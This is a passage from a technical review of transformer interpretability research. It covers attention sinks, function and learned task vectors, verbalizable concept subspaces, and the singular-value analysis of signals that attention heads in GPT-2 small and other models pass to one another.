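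The team repeated the interventions in pretrained models and measured the change in the final patch vectors. The results for idle sinks matched the toy task. Setting the sink's value to zero or taking it from another image had little effect, while substituting an ordinary value or removing access to the sink changed the vectors much more. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero caused a large change, so the heads were adding something that affected later computation.

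However, replacing a broadcast sink's value with the one from another image, or with the head's average sink value, had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. The broadcast vector must therefore be largely the same for every image. It works more like a fixed bias than information about the image, whereas the broadcast in the toy task changed with every sequence. These tests also measured only the final patch vectors, so they do not show which later heads responded, or whether the effect passed through attention patterns or MLPs.

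### Idle sinks in language models

Oskin tested the idea that sinks let a head do nothing by taking the attention a head in Mistral-7B gave to sinks and spreading it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, 0 and 8, this did more damage than zeroing the whole head. Attention on a sink is evidently not a substitute for attention on recent text. But neither change isolates the effect of the sink's own value, so the sink may still broadcast a small amount of information.

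Most heads are rarely completely idle. The median head gave sinks at least 90 percent of its attention for only 3.8 percent of tokens. When a head gives an idle sink only part of its attention, the sink scales down the head's output. For example, a head that gives the sink 60 percent of its attention writes 40 percent of what it would write if all its attention went to the other tokens in the same proportions.

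Some evidence suggests that some sinks do more than let a head do nothing. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains a classifier to detect false statements from the amount of attention that sinks receive. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with large value vectors, which would be odd if every sink were idle. This correlation does not establish that the model uses those vectors. *What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio et al., 2025) offers a rival, geometric account. It argues that sinks emerge very early in training because they give the model a stable coordinate system for representing tokens.

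### What keeps a sink in place

A head can attend to a sink only if the sink's key matches the head's queries, so something must write that key's content into the residual stream. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) traced this content in the LLaMa2 models. The unembedding matrix responds strongly to some directions in the residual stream and hardly at all to others. Cancedda sorted the directions by singular value and called the weakest 5 percent "dark", which is 256 of 5,120 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model.

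In this model, the MLP in layer 3 (of 40) writes a very large vector at the start token, almost entirely in the dark directions. This vector makes the start token a sink for heads in the following layers, until MLPs and heads in the last few layers erase it and replace it with the model's prediction for the next token.

Cancedda filtered the output of the layer-3 MLP to see which directions mattered. The loss stayed high when the filter removed only the dark 5 percent of directions, and fell only when it let them through. This alone could mean that dark directions carry information at many positions. To check, Cancedda swapped filtered parts of the residual stream between different texts. The swap changed every position except the start token, whose vector is the same in every text because the causal mask prevents it from attending to other tokens. The loss no longer depended sharply on the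 dark directions. The sharp dependence returned when Cancedda filtered only the start token.

Preserving the sink also makes other filtering much less harmful. A filter after layer 12 that kept the dark directions but removed another 25 percent raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Filters that removed dark directions often made the model repeat itself. Cancedda suggests this happens because heads that cannot use the sink copy too much from other tokens.

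This vector is a shared signal written mainly by one MLP rather than by an attention head. It lies in a known part of the residual stream, and removing it does great damage. Like other shared signals, it is hard to measure, because dark directions have almost no direct effect on the logits and act by changing where later heads attend. The filtering experiments measured loss and generated text but not the effect on each head, so they do not show how many heads stop using the sink. The signal also does not depend on the particular text, and amounts to a marker that draws attention to one position.

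Tokens other than the start token can become sinks. Cancedda found some that attract steady attention from later positions, and from about layer 13 their vectors contain an unusually large dark component. But these vectors point in different directions from the start token's, so Cancedda leaves open whether the tokens are additional sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also traces later sinks to MLP outputs. These sinks begin to appear at the depth where the start token's sink is weakest, and those with larger MLP outputs attract more attention and last for more layers.

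### Catch, tag and release

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that sinks in the middle of a text tag the tokens after them. A stretch of tokens attends to the sink, and the head copies the sink's value to each one. Deeper layers can then use this tag in the residual stream to pick out those tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heads use the sink at the first token to do nothing and the sinks that depend on the text to tag tokens.

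Such a tag can work through keys, unlike a vector that every token shares, because only some tokens have the tag. A later head can therefore attend to the tagged tokens as a group.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this can work with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Take the sequence 7, 3, separator, 4, 8, for which the correct answer is 6. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is very large. The first layer scores two tokens by their dot product. A number's score for the separator is $s$, so every token after the separator attends almost entirely to it, and the head adds $s$ to their second coordinate:

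| Token | Second coordinate before | Second coordinate after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Separator | −s | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | about s − 1 |
| 8 | −1 | about s − 1 |

In the second layer, the last token's score for each position is a large positive number times that position's second coordinate. The token therefore divides its attention equally between 4 and 8, averages their first coordinates and outputs 6. The theorem proves that these weights solve the task, but not that a large language model uses the same method.

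The evidence for that is mostly clustering. Zhang and colleagues gave a prompt to Phi-3 Medium and found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. When they projected the head's outputs onto the main directions in which those outputs vary, the tokens fell into groups according to which sink they attended to. A similar grouping appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has used the tags.

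But a vector written in layer 3 stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, so the grouping could persist to layer 17 without any head reading it. Tokens that attend to different sinks also tend to come from different parts of the prompt, which alone could explain the grouping.

Zhang and colleagues used three methods to prune Phi-3 Medium to half its size, where pruning means removing weights to make a model smaller. OATS, which keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix, preserved the sinks they examined, while the other two methods lost some of them. On a multiple-choice test, the three pruned models performed similarly without worked examples in the prompt, but the OATS model did better than the others as the number of examples grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tags that separate one example from the next. However, the pruning methods change weights throughout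 the model, so the gap could have many other causes. They also removed only the low-rank parts of one layer's attention weights, and the sinks disappeared in the head they examined there. This is causal evidence about what produces a sink, but it doesn't show which parts of the model read the tag.

A revised version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, adds probes showing that the tags carry information, such as whether a statement is true, but the probes don't show that any later head uses it. A direct test would replace the tag on tokens after one sink with the tag from another sink, leave the rest of those tokens' vectors unchanged, and record which later heads change where they attend.

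### Gates, registers and a global pathway

If sinks exist because heads have no other way to do nothing or to share a vector, then adding another way should change the sinks. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B has a built-in way for heads to do nothing. Each head's softmax includes an extra learned number, according to MIT HAN Lab, so the weights on actual tokens no longer have to sum to one. If two tokens both score 1 and the extra number is 5, the tokens together receive 3.5 percent of the attention.

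Gating achieves the same result after the attention step. The model computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token and multiplies the head's output by them, so the head can attend anywhere and still write almost nothing.

Register tokens are extra learned tokens that the model uses during computation and discards at the end. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers take over most of the attention that patches and the class token would otherwise attract as sinks. Most register sinks are idle and a smaller group broadcasts, so adding registers moves both kinds of sink without removing either.

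The team's own addition is a global pathway that handles broadcasts. It pools all the tokens into one vector and adds that vector back to each token, scaled by a gate. Because the pooled vector has no position in the sequence, no head can attend to it. In the toy broadcast task, the model kept broadcasting through attention even with the pathway added. The team then penalised the part of the attention output that all tokens share. Attention to the strongest source in layer 2 fell from 0.91 to 0.06 with almost no change in error, and the pathway carried the content instead.

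They also trained four larger vision transformers from scratch and counted how many of 368 heads had a sink in each image. ImageNet accuracy measures classification, and the ADE20K score measures how well a simple classifier can label regions of an image from the model's patch vectors.

| Model | Idle sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
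| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 |
| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 |
| Gating, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 |

Gating eliminated the idle sinks but increased the broadcast sinks about fortyfold. Adding the penalised pathway to the gated model removed 86 percent of the broadcast sinks. The model with the penalised pathway but no gating had the fewest broadcast sinks and the worst accuracy, so reducing sinks does not necessarily improve a model.

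The drop in idle sinks is weak evidence because the baseline had so few. The count required 90 percent of tokens to give the sink at least half their attention. When Fesser and colleagues required this of every token, the baseline had only 0.02 idle sinks per image, so gating had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still increased under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image.

That increase may still overstate how much broadcasting occurs, because the count classifies a sink only by the length of its value, and a gate acts after the head has mixed the values. A gated head could attend to a token with an ordinary value, close its gate and write nothing, yet still count as broadcasting. The penalty and pathway also may not account for the whole difference from the penalised models, because Fesser and colleagues trained each model once and started the two penalised ones with attention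 and MLP outputs scaled 10,000 times higher than in the other two.

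## Do heads also share task identity and other abstract content?

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model usually answers "slow". It infers the task from the examples without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Something in the residual stream must therefore distinguish a prompt listing opposites from one listing French translations. If a few heads write this information and many later heads use it, then task identity is also a shared signal, though much more abstract than the identity of the previous token.

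### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the heads that write task identity. Their main model, GPT-J, has 28 layers of 16 heads. They ran it on many prompts with correct examples of one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, where "hot" might be paired with "small". In these runs they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

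The ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks were mostly in the early-middle layers, and they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Adding up their average outputs for task $t$ gives the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ten heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. The team added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of new prompts, about a third of the way through each model's layers. The larger models needed more heads, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples.

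| Model | Layers | Vector added at layer | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 9 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 15 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Averaging the whole residual stream at one layer, instead of the outputs of ten heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5 percent. The function vector also works in ordinary sentences. With the vector for opposites, GPT-J completed 'The word "x" means' with an antonym 55 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent without it.

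The vector could work directly, by raising the logits of likely answers, and for some tasks this may be part of the explanation. Applying the unembedding to the country-capital vector gives Moscow, Bangkok and Paris as the top tokens. Todd and colleagues tested the idea by building substitute vectors that gave the top 100 tokens the same probabilities as the originals did. The country-capital substitute reached 58 percent accuracy, compared with 83 percent for the original, but the antonym substitute reached only 5 percent, compared with 48 percent. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers, where a purely direct effect would survive. Later components must therefore use the vector, at least for some tasks.

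Function vectors can also be combined to some extent. One task was to name the capital of the last country in a list. The team built a vector for it from three others:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

This gave GPT-J 60 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the vector extracted from the task itself and 32 percent for ten examples in the prompt. The same method failed at translating the last word into French, with 6 percent accuracy. The result for capitals suggests that the vector can have separate parts for choosing an item and for transforming it, and that different readers could use these parts.

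GPT-J's ten writers are a small fraction of its 448 heads, and adding the sum of their outputs, a single vector per task, changes the model's output. But the experiments did not identify the readers. The vector also combines outputs from several layers and is added at just one, so it does not exactly match anything in a normal run.

### Which heads use an injected task vector?

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, studied the parts of the model that read task signals, using a trained vector instead of one written by heads. They added the vector to the last token's residual stream and trained it by gradient descent to make the model give the right answers without examples. At layer 16 of the 32-layer Llama3.1-8B, the learned vector reached an average accuracy of 83 percent on seven tasks. A function vector added at the same place reached 37 percent, and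 eight examples in the prompt gave slightly under 80 percent.

Adding a vector $\theta$ at the last position $N$ changes what a later head copies. With the attention pattern held fixed, and normalisation aside, the head's output there gains the term

$$A_{NN}\, W_{OV}\, \theta$$

where $A_{NN}$ is the attention the last token gives to itself. To test this route, Yang and colleagues added up $W_{OV}\,\theta$ over all heads after the injection point, rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$, and injected it in place of $\theta$. They also added $\theta$ at the final layer to preserve its direct effect. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, while a similar reconstruction from MLPs restored much less.

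The result supports a role for OV circuits but does not isolate the effect that passes through values. The learned vector also changes the last token's queries, and the reconstructed vector can too, because it enters the residual stream at the same layer. The experiment compares OV circuits with MLPs but does not hold later attention patterns fixed.

The team then estimated how much the answer depends on each head after the injection layer. They multiplied the size of the head's output by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that output. They called the top-scoring 10 percent "key heads". Setting the outputs of these heads to zero reduced accuracy far more than doing the same to a random 10 percent.

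Random heads are a weak baseline, however, because many of them attended mostly to the first token, an attention sink, and probably wrote little. The score also measures a head's importance to the answer, not its dependence on the injected vector. A head that supports the answer in every prompt would score highly even if the vector had no effect on it. Comparing each key head's output with and without the vector would show whether the head depends on it.

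The key heads cluster in the layers just after layer 16 and again in the final layers. A vector trained for layer 24 resembles the unembedding directions of the task's answer words, so it can raise their logits fairly directly. Later layers must first rotate a vector trained for layer 8 towards those directions.

The vector may also represent something narrower than a task. A vector trained on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46 percent on RTE, a similar test with the same answer words, and close to zero on five other tasks. The shared answer words could explain much of the transfer to RTE. Since training can find a vector that outperforms real examples, the readers may also be responding to something the model's own heads never write.

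### Concepts the model can report

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and others published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It describes a part of the residual stream, called J-space, that contains concepts the model can put into words. The study's tool is the Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, define as the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final residual stream:

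$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Wang and Reid follow the original method and average over 1,000 text passages of 128 tokens. If $u_w$ is the unembedding vector for word $w$, then $J_\ell^\top u_w$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises the word's final logit on average.

The lens direction includes indirect effects as well as direct ones. For example, a stream might have two coordinates, with the logit for "Italy" equal to the second coordinate of the final vector, and a later component might add twice the first coordinate to the second. Writing 1 to the first coordinate then has no direct effect on the logit but raises it by 2 through the later component, so the lens direction is (2, 1). If the later component instead adds twice the first coordinate in half of all texts and subtracts it in the other half, the average effect is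 zero and the lens misses it.

J-space is the set of vectors that can be written as a sum of a few of these word directions with nonnegative coefficients. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) extract an activation's J-space component one word at a time. They pick the word whose direction best matches the activation, fit its coefficient, subtract the result, and repeat on the remainder, for up to 16 words. They report that in the original study, J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in activations, but swapping one concept for another within it decisively changed the output.

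Wang and Reid give an example from Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. On the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed "Italy" in the middle layers, although the word never appears in the prompt. At that distance from the output, the lens summarized the whole activation poorly, and its top word matched the model's actual prediction only 2 percent of the time.

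The swaps have been harder to reproduce in other models. When Dawlah and colleagues swapped concepts at one layer in three open models, the probability of the substituted concept rose by less than half a percentage point. Editing only one layer may not be enough. Wang and Reid found that Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, rebuilds its concepts in every pass, so an edit works only if it covers all the remaining passes.

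The workspace study also reports heads that relay J-space content from one position to another. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) states that these heads were chosen from their weights and ablated at every position. This also removes what a head writes using content already at the same position, so it cannot show how much the heads matter for carrying content between positions.

### How a concept reaches the position that needs it

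Mazaheri tested transport more directly. Each prompt contained a table assigning letters to four languages, followed by a three-sentence passage. The question was which letter matched the passage's language, so the model had to identify the language and look up its letter without naming the language. In a control, the question was whether the passage contained a question mark.

Mazaheri patched activations at the last few tokens of the prompt with those from a prompt in another language. Mazaheri then used the lens three to five layers later to measure how highly the other language ranked among all words in the vocabulary. In Qwen3.6-27B, the effect was concentrated around layer 39. Patching the residual stream there moved the other language's rank 25 to 38 times as far, on a logarithmic scale, as any patch tested below that region.

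Most of the effect came from attention. On a scale where one unit is a tenfold improvement in rank, patching the whole stream at layer 39 had an effect of 1.91, and patching only the attention output had an effect of 1.62. Patching in the same layer's MLP output made the other language less visible, with an effect of −0.40.

One head, number 15 of the 24 in layer 39, accounted for nearly all of the attention effect on the lens. But its effect on the answer was small:

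| Patched at layer 39 | Effect on the lens | Effect on the answer's score | Answers changed as predicted, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 1.83 | 2.56 | 29 |
| All attention heads | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Head 15 alone | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0 |

The head therefore converts the language into a form the lens can decode, but that alone is rarely enough to change the answer. Ablating the head lowered accuracy by 6 points, with an interval that included zero. The head-level results on this task also come from a single pairing of prompts, and Mazaheri shows that small head effects often disappear with a different pairing. On a second task, tracking objects as they swap places, head 15 accounted for about a fifth of the stream's effect, and no head dominated.

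The transport also depends on the task. For the same passage, attention at layer 39 moved about 16 times as much when the question required the language as when it asked about question marks.

Almost all results for the earlier layers were null. None of the twelve patches between layers 24 and 33 made the other language more visible. These results do not show that the information was absent, because a linear probe at the question's position identified the language with 58 percent accuracy even in the control condition, compared with 9 percent for shuffled labels.

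Early patches may also fail because the model reverses them. The effect of patching in a language at layer 33 had disappeared by a later readout, while about half the effect survived from a patch at layer 36 and all of it from a patch at layer 39. Mazaheri suspects that later heads attend to the unchanged passage again and restore the original language. Preventing them from attending to the passage after an early patch would test this. Patching parts of the passage itself also had no effect, so it remains unclear which components first determine the language.

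### Early heads or middle layers?

These signals appear deeper in the model than the position signals that heads in layers 0 and 1 write. The table lists the layers as a fraction of each model's depth.

| Content | Model | Layers involved | Total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task identity | GPT-J | Vector added at 9 | 28 | 32% |
| Learned task vector | Llama3.1-8B | Vector added at 16 | 32 | 50% |
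| Concepts in J-space | Qwen3.6-27B | 24 to 59 | 64 | 38–92% |
| Passage language | Qwen3.6-27B | Around 39 | 64 | 61% |
| Passage language | gemma-4-31B-it | 37 | 62 | 60% |

Abstract content appears mostly in the middle layers. Function vectors are the borderline case. The heads that write them are at about the same relative depth as L4H11, the previous-token head in the fifth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. These heads are not at the start of the model, but they are early relative to the layers through which the vectors take effect.

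This order is expected. A head can mark a position or copy the previous token using little more than the embeddings, but it can signal that the task is about opposites only if earlier layers have already related the example words to one another.

### What a workspace claim adds

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space of limited capacity and many specialised processes can use it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the workspace study, lists two requirements for a conscious machine under this theory. Information must be globally available for flexible use, and the system must be able to gather information about itself and use it in its reasoning.

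A workspace must accept many kinds of content, which compete for limited room, and its readers must do something with that content, such as combining it with what they already have. Having many heads read one direction would not by itself meet either requirement. The previous-token signal, for example, has many readers, but it carries one kind of content for a fairly fixed set of uses.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a test for that last condition. One module of a small model stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers take the first module's message from the second input, insert it into the first, and ask where the football is:

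- "Room" means that the second module ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message already contained the answer and the module passed it on.
- "Hospital" means that the message named Bill and the module looked him up in its own memory.

Ablation cannot distinguish the last two, because cutting the channel would make the answer wrong in both. In He and Wu's model, which has 6.9 million parameters, the inserted message produced a "hospital"-type answer in 97 percent of cases. It worked by changing what the second module retrieved from its memory, and restoring that module's original memory queries undid the effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In a version with three receivers, each with different knowledge, a single message led all three to their own correct combination 84 percent of the time.

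This model was built with a workspace as the only path between its modules. A pretrained transformer has many other paths, so the result shows that the test can detect a functioning workspace, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models have one.

The evidence on J-space is strongest for variety of content, since every word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and weaker for use of that content. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether J-space encodes who did what to whom, which a reader would need to tell "the doctor treated the nurse" from the reverse. In Qwen3.6-27B, a linear probe recovered these roles with 99 percent accuracy from the full residual stream but only 59 percent from J-space, compared with 64 percent from a random subspace of the same size and 50 percent by guessing.

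They also removed the ten most active J-space directions at the token for the doctor or nurse, about three quarters of the way through each model. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, which has 62 layers, accuracy on roles fell from 99 to 74 percent, while removing random directions did almost no damage. In Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell only from 79 to 77 percent. In Gemma-3-12B it fell further, but so did the model's recall of which person fitted a description, so the damage was not specific to roles. Even the drop in Gemma-3-27B-IT does not show which later heads read the signal, because one head or a hundred could be responsible.

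## How can the direction that carries a signal between heads be found?

An attention head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 dimensions, but a later head may respond to only one or two of them. Ablating the whole earlier head doesn't show which ones. To check whether several heads read the same signal, researchers first have to find the directions that each head responds to. They developed most of their methods on a circuit in GPT-2 small whose main heads they already knew.

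### The indirect object circuit

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, requires the model to copy one of two names from the prompt and avoid the one that appears twice. Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the heads responsible in 2022, largely with path patching. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) then used the map to study what the heads send one another.

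| Type of head | Examples | Position where it writes | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L3H0 | Second "John" | This name has appeared before |
| Induction | L5H5 | Second "John" | The same information, by another route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Final "to" | Which name to avoid |
| Name mover | L9H9 | Final "to" | The name to output |

At the second "John", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "John" and writes a signal that the name is repeated. Induction heads produce a similar signal using the output of previous-token heads such as L4H11, which mark the token after the first "John". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from the final "to" back to the second "John" and copy this information to the end of the prompt, which is value composition. Their output then changes the queries of the name movers, which is query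 composition. The name movers therefore attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy what they attend to into the prediction.

The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 of a twelve-layer model, so they are early only relative to the name movers, which begin in layer 9. They influence the name movers by changing where the name movers attend.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of directions

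Written out in GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates, a head's attention score is a sum of 589,824 products. Singular value decomposition (SVD) reduces it to 64 terms. It rewrites the QK matrix as

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $u_k$ all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is a nonnegative number that sets the strength of each pair. Up to the constant scaling, the score becomes

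$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i^\top u_k)\,(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term pairs one query direction with one key direction. It is large only if the destination has a large component along $u_k$ and the source has a large component along $v_k$.

An invented head with a two-dimensional residual stream shows how this helps. Let its QK matrix be

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

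The decomposition has two pairs. The stronger pair has $\sigma = 10$, query direction $(1, 0)$ and key direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The weaker pair has $\sigma = 5$, query direction $(0, 1)$ and key direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Suppose the destination vector is $(1, 1)$, the source vector is $(1, 0.5)$, and an earlier head contributed $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the source vector.

| Part of the source vector | Stronger pair | Weaker pair | Score |
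|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier head's write, (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Everything else, (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Whole vector, (1, 0.5) | 10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |

The stronger pair's whole contribution comes from the earlier head's write. Without that write, the score would fall from 7.5 to −2.5. If the destination vector were $(0, 1)$, the same write would add nothing to the score, because that vector has no component along the stronger pair's query direction.

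Real signals may not line up this neatly with singular vectors. The decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, but a model can store two pieces of information along directions that aren't. The decomposition also isn't unique if two singular values are equal, because rotating their left and right singular vectors by the same angle gives an equally valid answer. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a singular direction corresponds to something the model uses.

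### Steering a name mover with one component

Merullo and colleagues applied the decomposition to the writer. They split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which can write only along a single line in the residual stream. They then measured how strongly each component connects to the QK matrix of the name mover L9H9, using the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

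$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_1 W_2\|_F}{\|W_1\|_F\, \|W_2\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a single component, the writer's singular value cancels out of the fraction, so the score depends only on how strongly the reader responds to the component's output direction, not on how strongly the writer uses it.

When Merullo and colleagues computed the score for whole heads, pairs from the known circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. This may be because the squared score of a whole head is a weighted average over its components, so one strong connection can barely raise the score if the others are weak. For example, if a head has 64 equally strong components, one scoring 0.5 and the rest 0.05, the whole head scores only 0.08.

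Scoring the components separately revealed clear outliers. One component of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the head's average, and the other S-inhibition heads also had a dominant component. The duplicate-token head L3H0 connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components. However, no component stood out in the connection from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5. This is expected because a single dimension can encode a choice between two names but not the identity of the previous token.

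#### Removing and replacing the component

To test whether the name mover used these components, Merullo and colleagues removed them from the weights by setting individual singular values to zero. They measured L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", a difference they call the inhibition score. Removing the best-connected component from one head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14 percent, although the edit to L7H3 had little effect.

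Keeping only the best-connected of the 64 components in each S-inhibition head reduced the average inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The next head therefore does not necessarily use the direction that the earlier head writes to most strongly.

The researchers also replaced the entire output of L8H10 with a vector along its best-connected component and varied the vector's length and sign. The repeated name came first in half of their 200 prompts and second in the other half. With one sign, the vector made L9H9 avoid the first name, and with the opposite sign it made L9H9 avoid the second. The vector came from the model's weights and contained nothing from the prompt, so the component carries a position in a list, such as "first name" or "second name", rather than the name itself. Outputs from random heads and components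 outside the channel did not have this effect.

Changing attention might not change the answer, so the team also patched these directions between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The patch reduced the logit difference between the two names by 97.5 percent on average, but it made the model choose the other name only 35 percent of the time. A vector that other researchers had optimised for this purpose did somewhat better, reducing the difference by 111.5 percent and changing the model's choice 45.1 percent of the time. The team made this comparison partly to guard against misleading subspace patches, which can change an answer through directions the model does not normally use.

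#### From two names to a list

The signal is not specific to names. On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested these heads on a shopping task. The first sentence names 3 to 20 objects, the second repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object.

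Changing one component could direct L9H9 only to the first or last object. Changing three components together could also direct it to objects in the middle, and each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew and started to break up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the components to the correct object's region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51 percent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

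This intervention shows that L9H9 can use a more precise signal than it normally receives. It isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the region was chosen using the correct answer.

#### A strong connection with another function

L8H3, which is not in the original circuit, also has a component with a strong connection to L9H9. Removing that component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. L8H3 attends to words that would make a plausible continuation. For example, it attends strongly from "eating" back to "pork", but not from "drinking" to "pork". Adding its component's output to the residual stream sometimes moved L9H9's attention towards the word L8H3 attended to, but the results varied between texts.

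A composition score can therefore show that two heads are connected without showing what signal passes between them. L9H9 appears to read at least two signals, so two heads that write to it don't necessarily send the same one, even if their composition scores with it are high.

#### The same channel in Pythia

Merullo and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Pythia-160M, where the S-inhibition head L6H6 influences a name mover, L9H5, mainly through one component. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so the researchers could track how this component developed. They measured how well it separated prompts in which the model should avoid the first name from prompts in which it should avoid the second.

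They also edited earlier checkpoints, where adding the fully trained component to the S-inhibition head strengthened inhibition and subtracting it weakened inhibition. Later parts of the model could therefore already respond to the direction that the finished head would use. The experiment followed one component in one small model, so it doesn't establish whether writers generally develop before or after their readers.

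### Finding the directions used on a particular prompt

The composition score depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) instead decomposed the reading head's QK matrix and examined the terms for one pair of tokens at a time. In GPT-2 small, a few large positive terms typically accounted for most of the pair's attention score, and these terms varied with the input.

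They treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Suppose a score of 7 consists of the terms 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2. The last four add up to −1, and including the 3 would make the total positive, so the signal is 5 and 3. In practice, the signal was usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three.

Each remaining term gives a query direction and a key direction. Franco and Crovella project every earlier head's output onto these directions to estimate how much it contributed to the score. They then repeat the process for the largest contributors. On 256 indirect object prompts, the traces generally led back to heads that researchers already associated with the task, and the connections generally had a causal effect on the model's performance.

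The rule treats every negative term as noise, even though a negative term could come from a signal that lowers attention. It also explains each score in isolation, although a head's attention depends on how scores differ across positions.

#### The smallest set of signals

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, addressed the competition between positions. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written to that subspace. The softmax makes this hard to solve directly, so they use a linear substitute called relative attention. For a destination at position $d$ and a source at position $s$, with raw scores $a_{dj}$, it is

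$$c_{ds} = a_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1} \sum_{j \le d,\ j \ne s} a_{dj}$$

which is the source's score minus the average score of its competitors. If a source receives more than an equal share of attention, its relative attention must be positive. The reverse is not true. If the source scores 2 and its two competitors score 5 and −3, relative attention is 1, but the source receives only 4.7 percent of the attention.

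Because relative attention is linear, it splits exactly into a contribution for each pair of singular directions. The method keeps the fewest pairs whose contributions add up to the total. These pairs define the subspace. The method then keeps the fewest earlier components whose writes to the subspace account for the total.

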